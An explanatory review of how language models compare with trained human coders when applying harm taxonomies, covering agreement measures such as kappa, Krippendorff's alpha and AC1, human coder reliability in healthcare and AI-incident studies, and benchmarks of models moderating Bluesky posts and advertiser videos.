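# How reliably language models apply harm taxonomies compared with trained human coders

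## Harm taxonomies, trained coders and the measures of agreement

A harm taxonomy is a fixed set of categories, often with severity levels, for classifying harmful content or events. Social media platforms use harm taxonomies to decide which posts break their rules, people who run AI incident databases use them to organise reports, and chatbot companies use them to check what their products write. People used to do this sorting by hand, but language models now do much of it, mainly because there is too much text for people to read. The OECD uses language models to catalogue AI incidents from the news, and its catalogue holds more than 17,000, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own study of complaints about AI on Reddit took about 10.7 million calls to a cheap Google model and cost roughly $3,500 in total, a price at which no team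 of people could do the work. It is still unclear whether the models' labels match those that trained people would assign.

Coders need more than a category's name to decide what belongs in it. To collect posts about "AI harm", Rowe and colleagues defined it as negative concerns or actual bad outcomes, direct or indirect, that stem from the use or deployment of AI. They excluded complaints about "bots" unless the post refers explicitly to an AI capability. A post about a harm that has not happened counts only if the writer clearly expresses a psychological harm such as anxiety, dread or distress. A prediction that AI will abolish accountancy therefore counts only if the writer also expresses such distress, for example by saying that they cannot sleep for worry.

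A taxonomy also needs rules for choosing between similar categories. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded the harm under "Autonomy" rather than "Physical & Health" because the student lost their liberty but suffered no bodily injury. A reader with only the two category names could defend either choice. Coders settle such cases with a codebook, which contains rules, exceptions and examples.

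### How people and models apply a codebook

A trained coder is a person who has learned a codebook and passed a check on practice items before starting the real work. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that novices vary more in their labels and that feedback, curated examples and repetition make them more consistent. Untrained crowdworkers lack this preparation, as do subject experts who have never studied the codebook.

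Jiao and colleagues followed the usual procedure. They took a first set of categories from earlier taxonomies, coded a pilot batch, and added categories where the old ones did not fit. Two team members then coded each remaining incident independently and discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label. Because the discussion always ends in agreement, agreement afterwards doesn't measure how clear the codebook was. The team therefore calculated agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, using the labels from before the discussion. This agreement between people coding the same items independently is the human baseline. The label settled by discussion, or by majority vote when there are more coders, is the reference label, which later comparisons treat as correct.

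To give a language model the same task, a researcher pastes the codebook into the prompt, adds one item, and asks for a label or a score, often with a short reason. The program repeats this for every item, and the model normally has no memory of the previous ones. In a small trial of automated classification for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the human reviewers worked from the same criteria and instructions as the models and could use only the incident reports. When the item is another model's output, researchers call the coding model an LLM judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot answer, including whether it was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it carried a warning.

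Researchers revise a model's prompt instead of giving it practice items. Rowe and colleagues ran their codebook on 200 random posts, reviewed the model's misclassifications, and clarified definitions or added codes. They went through this cycle three times. A model can also be inconsistent in ways that are easy to test. MIT ran each model three times on the same incident, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues presented the same answer in translation and in paraphrase. Both measured self-consistency, or how often a model gives the same label to the same content.

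The human task differs between studies. In the MIT trial, two reviewers coded the raw reports themselves. In the Reddit study, two researchers marked the codes the model had already assigned as correct or incorrect. Checking is much quicker, but a checker who sees a defensible label will probably accept it more often than a fresh coder would choose it, so figures from the two designs are not directly comparable.

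### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which coders agree with each other, or with themselves on a second pass, while validity is whether their labels are right. James stresses that high agreement establishes only reliability, since oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it too. If a codebook told coders to file every report containing the word "weapon" under physical violence, two coders would agree almost perfectly, and both would misfile the report about the bag of chips. A model with the same instruction would misfile it on every run, with excellent self-consistency. Low agreement may mean that the coders were careless or that the text supports two readings.

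Most harm categories have no independent record of the truth, so studies test validity against the reference label. A model described as "85% accurate" has therefore usually matched the consensus of two or three people on 85% of the items. If those people tend to make the same mistakes, a model scores higher by repeating them than by labelling the items correctly. The human baseline gives some idea of how dependable the reference labels are.

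### Agreement between coders

One example can illustrate most of the definitions. Two coders read 100 incident reports and mark each as harmful or harmless. Each coder marks 10 reports as harmful, but only 5 reports are marked harmful by both. So they agree on 5 harmful reports and 85 harmless ones, and disagree on 10.

**Percentage agreement** is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items, here 90%. It is a weak measure when harm is rare, because two coders who marked every item harmless without reading it would score 100%.

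**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that the coders' own category frequencies would produce by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

If each coder had marked 10 reports harmful at random, they would have agreed on "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Pe is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

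**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) reduces this to 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁), where n is the total number of labels, d is the number of items the coders label differently, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labels of each kind. In the example, 180 of the 200 labels are harmless and 20 are harmful, and the coders disagree on 10 reports, so alpha is 0.45. Alpha and kappa are close in this simple case, though James describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the two coders' labels and adjusts for sample size, while kappa keeps each coder's frequencies separate, so the two measures differ more when one coder marks far more harm than the other.

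Alpha is useful because it works with any number of coders, allows missing labels, and can treat categories as ordered. In one of Krippendorff's illustrations, four observers label twelve items on a five-point scale and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. Alpha is 0.74 if the five values are treated as names and 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements are between adjacent values. It is therefore hard to interpret a reported alpha without knowing which version the study used. Alpha also does not require a reference label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) treats each model as one more coder, calculates alpha between that model and each human coder separately, and compares the average with the average among the human coders.

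**Quadratic weighted kappa** is for ordered categories such as severity levels. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings:

κw = 1 − (sum of weighted observed disagreements) / (sum of weighted disagreements expected by chance)

Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. MIT used it for harm severity, where an exact-match score would have treated those two disagreements alike. Because the measure penalizes small disagreements lightly, a model that rates everything one step too severe can still score well on a long scale. With only two categories, the measure is the same as ordinary kappa.

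Some taxonomies let a coder attach several labels to one item. The **Jaccard index** measures agreement on such an item by dividing the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that either chose. If one coder tags a message as harassment and threat, and the other as harassment and privacy violation, they share one label out of three, for an index of 0.33. Researchers average the index over items. It doesn't correct for chance agreement, and it is undefined when neither coder chooses any label. Studies that score such items as perfect matches will get high averages when most of the material is harmless.

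### Scores against a reference label

With reference labels, researchers can calculate precision and recall for each category, which a single agreement figure does not separate. **Precision** is the share of flagged records that are truly harmful. **Recall** is the share of truly harmful records that the coder or model flagged. **F1** is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

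Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.81 for the filter that picked out harm posts on Reddit. They preferred high recall because a later stage could discard false alarms. They tested the filter on 50 posts the model had flagged and 50 it had not, and the scores correspond to 35 real harm posts in the flagged half and one in the other. But the model flagged only about a tenth of the 5.7 million posts. If one in 50 of the unflagged posts were a real harm post, the model would have missed some 100,000 and found roughly 400,000, so recall over the whole collection would be nearer 0.8. That estimate is very rough because it rests on a single miss, but it shows that recall depends on how the researchers drew the test sample.

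A taxonomy with many categories needs a way to combine their scores. **Micro-F1** adds up the hits, false alarms and misses across all categories and calculates one F1 from the totals, so common categories dominate it. When every item gets exactly one label and the calculation includes every label, micro-F1 equals the share of exact matches. **Macro-F1** calculates F1 for each category and averages the results, which gives rare and common categories the same weight. If the first coder in the 100-report example is the reference, the second coder's F1 is 0.50 for "harmful" and 0.94 for "harmless", which gives a micro-F1 of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.72. If a study of rare harms reports only micro-F1, readers can't tell how high agreement was on those harms.

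### Rare harms, high agreement and low kappa

If each coder in the example instead marks 50 of the 100 reports as harmful, with 45 in common, they still agree on 90 reports. But chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.50, so kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.80.

| Measure | Each coder marks 10 harmful | Each coder marks 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
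| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "harmful" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most items, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traced it to prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category. If two coders each label 95% of items correctly, whether or not the item is harmful, and err independently, they agree on about 90% of items at any prevalence. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the items are harmful to 0.45 when 5% are and 0.14 when 1% are.

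Gwet's remedy, **AC1**, keeps the form of kappa and replaces the chance term. The reasoning is that agreement can come about by chance only when at least one coder is guessing, and that two coders will then match about half the time. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels spread over the two categories. If p is the average share of items marked harmful, the chance term is

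Pe = 2p(1 − p)

The chance term in AC1, Pe, can never exceed 0.5, its value when p is one half, whereas the chance term in kappa can approach 1. In the first version of the example, p is 0.1, Pe is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. In the second version, AC1 and kappa are equal.

The gap between percent agreement and kappa or alpha is common in practice. When two researchers checked whether a model's summaries of 100 Reddit posts were factual, they agreed on 92% of them, with an AC1 of 0.91. Kappa was only 0.29 because they judged nearly all the summaries to be correct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more extreme case. On questions about regulated fields such as finance, two of their judges gave matching answers across languages 99.89% of the time on whether a response was a refusal, but alpha was 0.00 because almost no response was a refusal. A third judge gave the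 same answer throughout, which leaves alpha undefined.

For harm coding, a low kappa seems informative even when AC1 is high. In the first version, the coders agreed on 5 of the 15 reports that at least one of them marked as harmful, a level of disagreement that the AC1 of 0.88 does not reflect. Similarly, when one item in a hundred is harmful, about five in six of the items that each 95%-accurate coder flags are harmless. The coders' flags are much less useful than when harm is more common, although their skill is the same, and the low kappa reflects that. However, kappa cannot distinguish poor coders from a rare category. Readers can work out which it is if a study reports the full counts, or at least percentage agreement, kappa or alpha, and the prevalence.

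Many studies describe their agreement coefficient in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977): up to 0.20 is "slight", to 0.40 "fair", to 0.60 "moderate", to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch drew up the scale to discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's convention is stricter. As Jiao and colleagues report it, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80, which are "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, support only tentative ones. The choice of coefficient can also move a result from one band to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a "moderate" kappa of 0.565 and a "substantial" AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of psychiatric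 diagnoses. A review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advises against applying the bands to AC1.

With only 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75, so the agreement could be anywhere from "slight" to "substantial".

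## How well trained people agree when they code harm

Healthcare researchers have long measured harm by having clinicians read patients' records, so they have some of the fullest evidence on how far trained people agree. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, had GPs review up to a year of notes for each of 7,147 prisoners in 18 prisons. The GPs first took a course on prison healthcare and incident analysis, with example cases. They then described any harm in the notes that healthcare staff had caused through action or inaction.

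McFadzean and colleagues found that pairs of GPs agreed on whether there was avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Kappa was low partly because harm was rare, but the two figures also imply that both GPs saw harm in fewer than one in ten of the cases where at least one did. McFadzean and colleagues acknowledge that the GPs' agreement doesn't show that they detected harm accurately.

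The study team then judged the GPs' written accounts. On 335 cases the team and the GPs agreed only 69.0% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.37, because these cases had a more even mix of harm and no harm. The GPs often reported harm where the team saw poor care that had hurt nobody. Some of this disagreement probably came from the study's design, because the GPs were trained to include anything they suspected, to avoid missing cases, while the team coded only what the accounts explicitly stated.

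Agreement was much higher in Hope, Bowers and colleagues' *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (2026), which examined 1,000 reports about injectable drugs for dying patients that NHS staff had filed as "no harm". Two researchers independently screened the first 200 reports for inclusion, with a kappa of 0.95. Two researchers coded the severity of harm in a fifth of the reports, with a kappa of 0.79.

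Better training probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. They used the same classification system, and one of the two severity coders in the end-of-life study, Isobel McFadzean, was also the lead author of the prison review. But the prison GPs had to find incidents in long, patchy records, whereas the end-of-life coders graded short reports in which someone had already described what happened. The end-of-life coders also had detailed definitions of each level of severity. For example, mild harm included distress that soon passed, and the definition listed words that might indicate it, such as "frightened" and "humiliated".

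Using these definitions, the researchers reclassified 107 of the 388 eligible reports as harmful. Of these, 43 described psychological harm, which the national reporting system's definitions did not explicitly mention at the time. The staff who filed the reports knew the patients far better than the researchers did, but they used different definitions of harm.

### AI incidents and borderline prompts

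People who code AI incidents usually have less information than clinicians. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news stories and other public documents. Some of its entries carry labels from a harm taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The taxonomy separates tangible harm, which can be observed and verified, from intangible harm, which cannot be directly observed or has no physical effect. According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the labels, and a random selection goes through a further check, but mistakes still happen.

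Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining variation partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms were especially hard to record because annotators often cannot tell whether the harm happened or was only possible.

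Jiao and colleagues checked how well coders agreed on 150 child-related incidents. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", which records how the system or its users went wrong. Coders also flagged incidents where the reports confirmed no harm but a serious outcome was plausible, and kappa for that flag was 0.58. By Krippendorff's convention, even the highest of these figures supports only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding about failure modes as provisional.

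Agreement is also moderate on single chatbot prompts when researchers select the hard ones. To build their AIMS dataset, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (*Paved with True Intents*, 2026) ran a large collection of prompts through three automatic classifiers and kept those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students practised on 30 prompts and then labelled the rest on a four-point scale (completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful). For the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers merged the scale into "safe" and "harmful".

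Agreement would probably have been higher on a random sample of prompts, since this one left out the easy cases. But the team discarded 11% of the annotations, mainly for prompts that the students had marked as too ambiguous or did not want to label, and this probably raised agreement. The students' labels contradicted those in the original collection on 27.5% of prompts. A classifier that the team trained on the students' labels did slightly better on other safety data than one trained on the original ones, with an average F1 of 0.811 against 0.800, but this is only weak evidence that the students were right.

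The same study shows why a model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Ferrao and colleagues used a Google model to judge whether AI-written descriptions of a user's intent were faithful. On 100 examples, the model's kappa with a human expert was 0.48, while a second person who judged the same examples reached only 0.60 with the expert.

Greater expertise does not guarantee better agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of practising and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists scored each reply on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across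 the eight scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on ADHD.

These figures may make the disagreement look worse than it was. On average, a rating was only about half a point from the mean of the three ratings, and the correlation is lower when the replies are similar. But the psychiatrists really did disagree on one scale, which rated how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

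### Why coders disagree

Some disagreement is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers fitted a small set of rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Practice items and spot checks can catch this misunderstanding.

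Coders also make careless mistakes that gaps in the official definitions don't explain. For example, one of the "no harm" reports that Hope and colleagues reclassified described a nurse who gave a dying patient 15 mg of an antipsychotic instead of 1.5 mg. The patient died, and the researchers judged that the error had hastened the death.

Missing facts are harder to deal with. The prison GPs complained of sparse notes and missing letters, and staff may have given care they never recorded. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the reports contained too little information. Sometimes even the boundaries of an incident are unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note uncertainty about when the algorithm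 came into use and when the harm ended. They also note that an editor could record one incident or a separate one for each family.

A codebook can tell coders how to label an incident when facts are missing. In the AI Incident Database's taxonomy of the technical causes of failures, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on and their reason for the label. Two coders who would otherwise guess differently can then both choose "potential", and an editor can upgrade the label if more information comes out.

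Overlapping categories cause disagreement even when the facts are clear. Jiao and colleagues' coders had particular trouble separating "contextual norms violation", the use of AI in a setting where it breaks expectations of safety or age-appropriateness, from "governance noncompliance". For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The team coded this as a norms violation, but a coder could also see it as governance noncompliance because it failed to follow rules that protect children. The two categories cover 625 incidents, or 47% of the collection. The finding that norms violations are the most common failure therefore depends on a distinction the coders found difficult.

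A rule about which category takes priority can resolve much of this disagreement. When pupils at a Spanish school made fake nude images of their classmates, Jiao and colleagues coded the harm under dignity and representation instead of psychological harm, because it lay in how others saw the girls. McFadzean and colleagues avoided a similar dispute by having reviewers rate how avoidable each harm would have been in the community, and then how avoidable it was given the restrictions of prison life. In one case, officers refused to remove one of the two sets of handcuffs on a hospital patient, who developed pressure sores and later died. The reviewers rated the harm as totally unavoidable by the first standard and totally avoidable by the second. If there had been only one question about avoidability, two reviewers could have given opposite answers even if they agreed on what happened.

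Unclear thresholds of severity matter most in the middle of a scale. Ferrao and colleagues didn't define the two "uncertain" levels and told the students to use their own judgment. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, and the researchers cite this to support merging the scale into two labels. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also neighbours, and merging turns a small difference between them into a complete disagreement. It would probably help to define levels by how long an effect lasts and what treatment it needs, as the end-of-life study did. Such definitions are easier to write for injuries than for chatbot requests, where the harm is still hypothetical.

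Coders who understand the task and have the same facts can still disagree because their values differ. In Jafari and colleagues' interviews with psychiatrists, the strictest said that a reply earned a high score for stating its limits only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A more lenient colleague was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible, but one sentence in the rubric could have settled how to score such replies. Whoever wrote the rubric would have chosen which standard to apply, even though the psychiatrists would still disagree about what a good chatbot should say. Oesterling and colleagues similarly note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values.

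Personal background seems to explain only a small part of these differences. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 crowdworkers rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained just 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues told the raters to follow their own values, so background would probably matter less among coders who share a codebook.

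### Disagreement as error or as information

Most projects treat disagreement as error and remove it by discussion or majority vote. This makes sense when the codebook contains an answer that one coder missed. The DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot were wrong, and keeping their labels would only preserve the mistake. A database also needs a settled entry for each incident before anyone can count incidents by type.

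Li, Oesterling, Jafari and their colleagues argue that some of the disagreement is information worth keeping. A majority vote hides a particular group's objections. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Averages can mislead as well. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a reply a 4 for stating its limits, the strict one nearly always gave it a 2, and the resulting average of 3 reflected neither opinion.

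The argument is strongest where a project asks people what they personally consider harmful, as Li and colleagues did. It is weaker where trained coders apply a written rule, because they are judging whether an item fits the rule. But many codebooks leave part of the decision to the coder's judgment, as the AIMS scale did. Keeping every coder's label is therefore safer, since researchers can still calculate the majority later, whereas recording only the majority loses the individual labels.

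If some disagreements are legitimate, scoring against a single "correct" label also misstates how well a model is doing. Suppose five coders split three to two on every item in a test, and models are scored against the majority label. A model that always gives the majority's label scores 100%, although it agrees with only 60% of the individual labels. One that always gives the minority's label agrees with 40% of them but scores zero, the same as a model that never matches any coder.

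*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counted "ghost predictions", meaning model labels that none of an item's human annotators chose, for four models on four datasets of abusive or offensive posts. The larger models generally made fewer ghost predictions but were more confident in those they made. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether any person would choose the same label. The models tended to be less certain where people disagreed more, although this link was weaker in some datasets.

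The number of annotators has a large effect on these counts. The dataset with the fewest ghost predictions had about 32 annotators per item, and they used 92% of the available scale points on average, so almost any prediction would match at least one of them. In the other three datasets, five or six people labelled each item and used between 35% and 58% of the points. Some of the ghost predictions there may be minority opinions that a larger group of annotators would have included. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and dated from 2024, so larger current models may behave differently.

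Lai and colleagues also compared the models' ghost predictions with the labelling of different demographic groups. In three of the datasets, the ghost predictions were least similar to the labelling of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to that of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The researchers suggest that the models share a bias from their training data, but the method may have produced the pattern itself, because it reduces each annotator and each model to three numbers. The results were almost identical for all four models, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers used ghost predictions from the dataset that those annotators had actually labelled.

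## Comparisons with human moderators on platform content

Social media companies rarely publish their moderators' decisions, so most researchers who compare language models with moderators have instead used coding by members of their own team, crowdworkers, or reviewers at a company that checks videos for advertisers. Pinterest staff did publish a comparison with the platform's own trained reviewers in 2026, but they left out the absolute scores. In that study, the best models roughly matched a single reviewer. In the other studies, the results depend heavily on who did the human coding and how the researchers chose the posts.

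### Posts on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's moderation service attaches labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat" to posts, and the paper covers nine of these labels. Software assigns six of them using scores from a commercial image classifier, and human moderators assign the other three ("rude", "intolerance" and "threat").

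The benchmark has four groups of 1,000 posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the authors first coded 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook, which made them trained coders, though not professional moderators. They then independently judged whether each benchmark post was safe and which label applied, with a kappa of 0.813. A third author settled most of the disputes.

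The models received the text and images of each post along with Bluesky's policy. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall:

| Group of posts | Unsafe, according to the coders | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall | Gemini's F1 | F1 of Bluesky's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0 |
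| Verified organisations | 0% | no flags | no flags | undefined | undefined |

Gemini's F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled is only 0.01 higher than a program would score by flagging every post, because most of these posts are unsafe. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about two-thirds of the posts in this group that the coders considered safe. The other three models in the main comparison, GPT-5.6 and the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, also scored 0.92.

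The random posts are a better guide to how a model would perform on everything people post. Gemini missed a third of the unsafe posts in this sample. Nearly half of its flags were false alarms, because unsafe posts are so rare. Gemma and Qwen each scored 0.52, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. All these scores are imprecise because the random sample contains only about two dozen unsafe posts, so catching one more would raise a model's recall by about four percentage points.

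The coders also found the random posts difficult. Their kappa of 0.813 covers all four groups, and about 30% of those posts are unsafe. On the random posts, they initially disagreed about 31, more than the roughly 27 they finally labeled unsafe. Even if they had agreed on all 27 from the start, one coder's F1 against the other would have been only 0.64, and their kappa about 0.62. Gemini's 0.60 may therefore be close to what a single trained coder would achieve. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored Gemini against the coders' settled labels, not one coder's.

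Bluesky's own system found only about one in eight of the unsafe random posts but raised no false alarms. Its software requires high scores from the image classifier before it applies a label (such as at least 0.96 for self-harm), so it misses many borderline posts. It scored zero on the similar posts because the researchers picked posts it had not labelled. The researchers based the reference labels on their reading of Bluesky's public definitions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' internal rules, and a moderator who followed them might have left some of the "missed" posts alone.

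### More detail in the prompt

Majumdar and colleagues tested how much of the policy a model needs. The shortest prompt, at 242 words, had only the labels and a one-sentence definition of each. A second version added Bluesky's community guidelines as the rationale. These explain the platform's principles and list protected kinds of expression. A third added detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes. The longest prompt combined everything in about 3,000 words.

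The detailed rules helped every model on the random posts, raising F1 by up to 25% and roughly halving the share of posts they flagged. The rationale had a smaller and less consistent effect. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the coders did. The definition of "rude", for example, includes "crude language", which seems to cover someone swearing about a late train. The detailed rules exempt crude language that doesn't attack a person or group. The coders also treated untargeted strong language as safe, so the extra rules probably brought the models closer to the coders' codebook.

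Gemma made the same safe-or-unsafe decision with every version of the prompt for about 95% of the random posts, and Qwen did so for 96%. But the remaining 4% or 5% outnumber the unsafe posts in the sample, so a few dozen changed decisions can make a large difference to F1.

The researchers had Claude draft most of these detailed rules from the image classifier's documentation, and took some wording for the labels that people apply from Bluesky's transparency report. The experiment therefore tests whether a more detailed codebook helps, but not whether models can follow the codebook that Bluesky's own moderators use.

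The best model, Gemini, did about as well with examples as with rules. It scored 0.59 on the random posts when the prompt contained the short definitions and ten typical posts for each label, but this cost 2.7 times as much as using the full policy. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review worked less well, possibly because a harmless post looks worse next to the violations it most resembles. Across ten models, the share of safe random posts that were flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with similar ones, and many of these false alarms were for "rude".

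Neumann, Turk and Wyss (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in the prompt cannot fully control a model's behaviour. The clearest support in ModerationBench comes from Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to sort chatbot prompts and replies into a fixed harm taxonomy. With its own categories, it had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts and flagged 15% of the verified organisations' posts, all of which were safe. Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on the random posts to 0.24, but Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one taxonomy seems to have made the model worse at applying another.

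A newer safety model, Shieldstral, is supposed to accept any policy, but it scored only 0.13 because it flagged 34% of the random posts. The test may have put it at a disadvantage, because it was asked about ten labels separately and a post counted as unsafe if any answer passed the threshold. This gave it ten chances to raise a false alarm. Shieldstral also has only 3 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for the general Mistral model that scored 0.35.

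### When models choose different labels

All these F1 scores measure only whether a model correctly separates safe posts from unsafe ones, so labeling pornography as "rude" still counts as correct. To see whether models apply the individual categories in the same way, Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma's and Qwen's labels on the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Agreement was fairly high, with an AC1 of 0.78. When the models disagreed, Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual", or labeled a post safe where Gemma labeled it "rude".

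The researchers then asked each model to quote the parts of the policy that supported its label. In the disputes over sexual content, Gemma more often quoted the rules for "sexual", and Qwen those for "porn". The two definitions are hard to separate, since "porn" includes anything "overtly sexual or adult in nature" while "sexual" covers suggestive poses and partial nudity. In the disputes over rudeness, Gemma tended to quote the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions to it. The models quoted these passages after choosing a label, so the quotations may be justifications rather than causes of the choice. They still identify the passages that a clearer codebook would need to reconcile.

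Two of the authors judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, but their agreement with each other was low (kappa = 0.27). They preferred Gemma's "sexual" to Qwen's "porn" in 89% of cases. When the models disagreed over whether content was "rude" or safe, the two authors agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, so it is hard to say that either model was wrong. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Reddit, where models did worse on cases that moderators had disputed among themselves than on undisputed ones. The models also matched the moderators more consistently on decisions to remove content than to approve it.

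More context might settle some of these disputes. The coders and models in ModerationBench saw each post without the surrounding conversation, and a reply that looks insulting may be a joke between friends. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the missing context matters especially for the "rude" label.

### Professional reviewers of online videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test against professional reviewers that includes full scores. All the authors work at Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos and so has a commercial interest in the results. Zefr's reviewers coded 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories. One category covers drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and another covers death, injury and military conflict. The third, children's content, is not harmful in itself,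 but an alcohol company would want to avoid it.

The reviewers and the models considered only the first minute of each video. The models also received the video's title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. The researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and counted a category as present if the answer to any of its questions was "yes". The table gives F1 by category and the cost of coding the whole collection.

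| Coder | Drugs, alcohol and tobacco | Death, injury and conflict | Children's content | Overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | $28 |
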